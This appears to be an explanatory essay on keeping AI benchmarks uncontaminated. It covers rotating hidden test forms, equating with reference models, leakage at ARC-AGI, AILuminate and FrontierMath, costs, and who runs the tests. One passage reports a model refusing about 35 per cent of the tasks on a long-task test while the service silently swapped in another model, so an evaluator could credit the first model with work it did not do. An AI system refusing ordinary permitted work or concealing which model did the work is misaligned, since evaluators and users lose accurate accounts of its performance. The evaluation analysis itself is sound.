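At each release, an evaluator would test the new model on a fresh form and on the form used for the previous model. The evaluator would also run reference models on both forms to see which is harder, and could then estimate how much of the gain is real and how much comes from exposure to the old form. With 500 items per form, each estimate would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

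The battery would fail if forms leaked before their first use, or if models improved until every form was too easy. It would also need a steady supply of new forms, because three would last about ten weeks at the rate Anthropic released models in the second half of 2026.

### Benchmarks that already hide or replace items

The nonprofit ARC Prize runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI and sorts the tasks by who may see them. Anyone can download the public tasks. The semi-private tasks are for testing commercial models, so ARC Prize has to send them to the developers' computers. A few trusted parties can access the private tasks, which ARC Prize uses to decide its prize competition. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 semi-private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

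Developers must agree not to keep the semi-private tasks, and ARC Prize turns off web search during the test so that searches don't leak the tasks to the web. It still expects some leakage, so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks, since a narrowing gap may mean the semi-private tasks are leaking too.

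In the 2025 competition, ARC Prize used the semi-private tasks for the public standings and the private ones for the final ranking. An entrant who had tuned a program to the public standings would therefore have lost any gain that came from luck on the semi-private tasks when the final ranking was made.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how chat systems respond to hazardous requests. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons split them into a public practice test and a hidden official test. Each set has 12,000 prompts per language, according to MLCommons. Developers can also take an online practice test, which MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes as a very close approximation to the official one. They may not publish their practice results under MLCommons'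 name, but they can use the results to prepare.

MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) sets out a plan to replace prompts when the data show a need, for instance when nearly every system passes them or when they no longer separate good systems from bad ones. After each change, MLCommons will check that the set still covers all 12 kinds of hazard and a suitable range of difficulty. The plan cites BenchRisk, an independent review of 26 benchmarks, which gave AILuminate 75 out of 100 for longevity, compared with a median of 5. MLCommons still expects AILuminate to degrade, and was building the first working parts of the rotation system during 2026.

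*LiveBench* relies on new questions more than on secrecy. Its questions come from recent sources, such as news articles and mathematics competitions, and a program scores the answers. Steel's *General reasoning benchmark*, a page that tracks the results, describes monthly updates but gives 25 April 2025 as the latest release, so either the page is out of date or the updates have slowed.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

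FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The group's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the current total as 338 problems, 12 of them public. The 43 hardest make up Tier 4, and the rest Tiers 1–3.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath problems. It can see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50, which Epoch AI was still finalizing at publication. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that role publicly, but acknowledged that it could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

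In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that started the dispute, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. It also argued that AI companies benefit from uncontaminated tests. But a developer can gain from a test without training on it, for example by using the scores to choose between versions of a model.

The holdout set allows a partial check. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compare how two OpenAI models did on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on problems whose solutions it didn't have.

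| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 result and found neither GPT-5.4 difference statistically significant, but exposure to the problems could still have given the models an advantage. On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had solutions to 237 problems and lacked them for 53, so the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about ±15 points. The Tier 4 results suggest that the held-out problems there were easier, which could hide a gain from exposure. Because OpenAI has exclusive access, models from other developers could serve as reference models. If they also did much better on the held-out problems, those problems would probably be easier.

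### A schedule for the forms

A rotating battery would add reference models to the comparisons that ARC Prize and Epoch AI already make. It would also include a reserve form that no outside model has taken.

| Release | Fresh form | Repeated form | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | A | none | B |
| Second model | B | A | C |
| Third model | C | B | D |
| Fourth model | D | C | E |

The evaluator tests reference models on every form, including the reserve, using its own computers, so it can find out if a form is much too hard before a developer's model takes it. If Form B leaks shortly before the second release, Form C can replace it. The evaluator uses each form for two releases and then retires it.

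The reference models must not have trained on either form, because a difference in their scores could then come from exposure rather than difficulty. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that ARC Prize calibrated a new semi-private set in 2024 by running several systems on it and on the public set. Claude 3.5 scored 21 per cent on the public tasks and 14 on the new ones, the program that won the 2020 competition scored 39 and 17, and a system by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42 and 43. The new tasks may have been harder, but the public ones had been available for tuning, so the scores alone cannot separate the two effects.

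The evaluator also has to keep the test conditions the same between forms. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private tasks with one setup and 99.9 per cent with another. The first setup let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep. The second also preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. An evaluator who changed setups between forms could have mistaken the 37-point difference for progress.

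Even a change of wording can make a comparison invalid. According to a repost of ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation revised its standard prompt but did not retest six earlier models because retesting would have cost about $40,000. Under the stricter rule in MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, any change that affects how a system works from end to end creates a different system.

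Finally, the developer should name one version of the model before the test, and the evaluator should publish its score whatever it is. Otherwise the developer could test many versions and report only the one with the luckiest score. ARC Prize tells developers not to use its evaluations as a development tool. When it tests a model before release, it publishes the results within 30 days of the release.

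### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 60 per cent on Form A. Its successor scores 74 on Form A and 66 on Form B. The reference models score 2 points lower on Form B than on Form A, so the evaluator adds 2 points to the successor's score on B:

- score on B, converted to the scale of A: 66 + 2 = 68
- gain in ability: 68 − 60 = 8
- advantage from exposure to A: 74 − 68 = 6

An evaluator who used only Form A would have reported a gain of 14 points. Comparing the raw scores on the two fresh forms would have shown a gain of 6 points, which matches the exposure estimate only by coincidence.

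The calculation assumes that the first model had not been exposed to Form A, nor its successor to Form B. Suppose leaked items on Form B added 3 points to the successor's score. Without them, it would have scored 65 on the scale of Form A, so ability rose by only 5 points and exposure to Form A added 9. A leak in the fresh form therefore leads to overestimating the gain in ability and underestimating the effect of exposure to the old form.

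It also assumes that Form B is 2 points harder for the successor, as it is for the reference models. If the successor finds the two forms equally hard, the gain in ability is 6 points and the exposure advantage is 8.

Some of the 8 points may also come from preparation for this kind of test, because both forms have the same format. Claude Opus 5 may be an example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 but statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The two benchmarks may measure different skills, but an evaluator who occasionally used a test with another format would be more likely to notice such preparation.

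### The margin of error

Suppose each form has 500 items, each model takes it once, and there are five reference models with accuracy near 60 per cent. Suppose also that the sources of chance variation are as in the last section's example. Equating then removes the two-fifths of the variance that comes from difficulty all models share, leaving 0.6 × p(1 − p) for each item. The reference models' own errors add about 0.029 per form. The 95 per cent margin for the gain in ability is

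1.96 × √((0.6 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.224 + 2 × 0.029) / 500) = 0.051

or 5.1 percentage points. The same calculation for the exposure advantage, with accuracies of 74 and 66 per cent, gives 4.9 points. Ability therefore rose by somewhere between 3 and 13 points, and exposure was worth between 1 and 11. If Form B happened to suit the successor, the estimate of ability is too high and the estimate of exposure is too low by the same amount, since the two have to add up to the 14-point gain on Form A.

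An exposure advantage of 2 or 3 points would be too small to detect in a single comparison. The evaluator would need forms of 2,000 items to halve the margins of error.

A cheaper improvement is to run the previous model on Form B. Its developer finished training it before either form was in use, so it can serve as a reference model, and it probably resembles its successor more than the other reference models do. If it scored 58 on Form B, the successor's 66 would be a direct gain of 8 points. If the two models' results on each item correlate at 0.8, the margin falls to about 2.7 points for ability and 3.7 for exposure. Leaked answers would probably weaken the correlation on Form A, so the exposure figure is optimistic. The comparison is only possible if the developer keeps the old model available.

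### How many forms would a year use?

Three forms were enough in Baltimore, where volunteers waited six to eight years between tests and had time to forget the old designs. Waiting does not make a leaked AI test safe to reuse, because copies may stay on the web, where each new model can train on them. An evaluator cannot confirm that every copy is gone, and so has to retire a leaked form permanently.

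AI models also arrive much faster. ARC Prize's results page has 38 entries dated from 9 June to 20 November 2026, a period of 165 days. Seven are from Anthropic, seven from Google and five from OpenAI. At the same pace for a whole year, with 500 items per form, an evaluator would need:

| Plan | Forms a year | Items a year |
|---|---|---|
| A new form for every entry | 84 | 42,000 |
| A new form for each Anthropic entry | 15 or 16 | about 7,700 |
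| A new form for each OpenAI entry | 11 | 5,500 |
| One form a month, shared by all developers | 12 | 6,000 |
| One form a quarter, shared by all developers | 4 | 2,000 |

The true number of releases is higher, because ARC Prize tests only selected models and some entries cover several at once.

Giving every model released in the same month the same form looks like the best compromise. Those models could be compared on the same items, and a developer would have little time to train on a form before the next one replaced it. Developers who release two models in a month would need an exception. OpenAI's GPT-6 is dated 2 September and GPT-6.1 Sol 29 September, so OpenAI could have trained the second on items from the first one's test. The second model's test should wait for the October form or use the reserve.

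Most existing test sets are too small for a rotating battery. AILuminate's 12,000 hidden prompts in one language would make 24 forms of 500 prompts each, enough for two years of monthly tests. ARC-AGI-2's 120 semi-private tasks would fill less than a quarter of one form, and FrontierMath's private problems would not fill a form either.

### When every form is too easy

A new form of equal difficulty does not help once models can solve nearly all the items. ARC-AGI-3 reached that point within months of its launch in March 2026. The best score on ARC Prize's results page was 7.8 per cent on 9 July, 30.2 per cent on 24 July and 99.95 per cent on 2 September. The choice of setup explains part of the last jump, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent even with the standard setup.

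Scores on the older versions are also close to the maximum. GPT-6.2 scores 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the prize competition passed 85 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The winning score was 91.25 per cent, compared with 24.03 per cent the year before.

The exposure estimate works less well when scores are near the maximum. If a model scores 99 per cent on an equally hard fresh form, it can gain at most one percentage point on the old form, even if every answer has leaked. ARC Prize's check has the same weakness, because the gap between public and semi-private scores must shrink as both approach 100 per cent.

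The evaluator then has to write harder forms, which are no longer alternate forms of the old ones, and link the two scales. Reference models may be too weak for this. DeepSeek usually publishes its models' weights, so an evaluator could run them privately, but the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 5.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The evaluator could learn little from its results about which tasks are hard for Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 99.1 per cent. Recent commercial models would be more useful, but the evaluator would have to send the items to the companies that run them.

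This also limits how many forms are worth writing at once. A pool written for several years of tests could be too easy after six months. An evaluator could write six monthly forms at a time and include many items that no current model can solve. Those items would add little information at first, so the early scores would be less precise.

### Who should run the test?

The answer determines who can see the items.

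| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the test | Whatever the developer reports | Items, answers and scores |
| An outside evaluator sends items to the developer's computers | Items and the model's answers | Items as they arrive, unless safeguards prevent it |
| An outside evaluator runs a copy of the model | Everything, including the weights | Only what the evaluator reports |
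| Both use a secure computing environment | Items and results, but not the weights | The model, but not the items |

A developer can test cheaply and often, but its own staff then handle the items. That may be fine for practice forms, but it defeats the purpose of a hidden form. Most outside evaluators of commercial models send their items to the developer and rely on its agreement not to keep them.

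Such agreements can fall through. When Claude Fable 5 was released, Anthropic's rules required it to retain the data users sent. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms and said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions. Its results page now lists Fable 5 scores for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but none for ARC-AGI-3.

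The same article reports that a commercial service can also switch models during a test. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks, and the service switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. It recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the response, so an evaluator who missed the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators reported results both with and without the affected tasks.

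Safety tests can also look like abuse. AILuminate's prompts ask for harmful material, and sending thousands of them would trigger a provider's abuse alerts. MLCommons therefore arranges approved channels with each provider, which gives the provider advance notice of a test. An evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves when nobody seems to be testing it may have to accept a less realistic test.

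A secure environment could remove the need to trust a promise about the items. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a Google trial with a Gemini Flash Lite model. The model runs on the test prompts inside a protected part of Google's cloud, and cryptographic checks confirm that Google cannot see the prompts and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights. Partners in the trial include MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

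This is the most promising arrangement for a rotating battery, because a form could stay secret even after its first use. But it is new, and the trial used one of Google's smaller models on Google's own cloud. Evaluators would still have to trust the design of the environment. A developer could also still learn something from the scores, so the limits on repeated testing would still apply.

### What would it cost?

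Tests in which a model takes many actions can be expensive. ARC Prize reports that single runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost from about $17,000 to $48,000, above the $10,000 limit in the organisation's policy. Letting the model reason more sometimes made a run cheaper, because the model finished the games in fewer actions.

Under the schedule above, the new model takes two forms and its predecessor takes one. At $18,000 a run, each release costs $54,000, not counting the reference models. A test of short questions would cost much less to run, and writing the items might be the main expense. If it costs $100 to write and check an item, a 500-item form costs $50,000 and a year of monthly forms costs $600,000.

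Developers could share that bill, but the terms of their funding matter. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath gave it ownership of the problems and access to most of the solutions. ARC Prize also accepts donations and free computing from AI companies, but its policy gives donors no access to hidden tasks and no say over what it tests or when it publishes.

### Can anyone check secret items?

Critics of hidden tests can point to FrontierMath. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems, and Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI disclosed in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it released a corrected version, with 135 of the original 350 problems fixed and 12 removed, or 42 per cent in total. For 19 months, people had compared models on a test with faults that outsiders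 had little chance of finding.

Errors in an answer key add noise and also bias scores against strong models, which lose the most points. Suppose 10 per cent of the answers in Form B's key are wrong and Form A's key has no errors. On Form B, reference models that would otherwise score 40 per cent lose 4 points, and a new model that would otherwise score 90 loses 9. Mean equating adds 4 points to every Form B score, so the new model's score is still 5 points too low.

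The evaluator can answer the objection by publishing each form after retiring it, along with the answers and the reference models' results. With monthly forms, outsiders would wait about two months to see the items behind a score. If they found errors, the evaluator could recalculate the old scores. Outsiders could also estimate how many errors are in the current form, provided the same people had written and checked it.

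A small random sample can reveal a high error rate. If 42 per cent of a large set is faulty, 12 items chosen at random will include about five faulty ones on average, and the chance of finding none is about one in 700. The items have to be chosen at random because an evaluator looking for good examples is likely to pick sound ones. Detecting a lower error rate takes a larger sample. If 2 per cent of items were faulty, a random sample of 50 would contain no faulty items more than a third of the time.

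Publishing forms also helps developers prepare. After a year of monthly tests, they would have about 6,000 items written to the same specification as the next form. Any hidden item that closely resembled a published one would in effect have leaked, so the evaluator would have to search each new form for near-copies before using it. Publishing only a sample of each retired form would reduce the problem but weaken the check.

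Private checks can help before a form is used. MLCommons plans to record who wrote each prompt, by what method and why it was included, and to publish its methods while keeping the prompts private. These records show whether people followed the procedure, but an answer can be wrong even when they did. AI models can also find many errors, as they did in Epoch AI's review. But if an evaluator uses a commercial model for the review, the model's developer receives the test items, so the review needs the same protection as the test.

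Even careful private reviewers can miss what a wider public would know. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI found that the model had probably used a 2011 preprint to skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

Another option is to use problems that need no secret answers. Epoch AI also tests models on public, unsolved mathematics problems from a website devoted to Paul Erdős's questions. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and three days. Where possible, Epoch AI links to a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Seventeen of the problems now have solutions. By Epoch AI's count on 29 October 2026, every model it had tested had a published knowledge cutoff earlier than any of these solutions, but a later model may train on them.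 The evaluator cannot simply write an equally hard replacement for a solved problem, because nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is.
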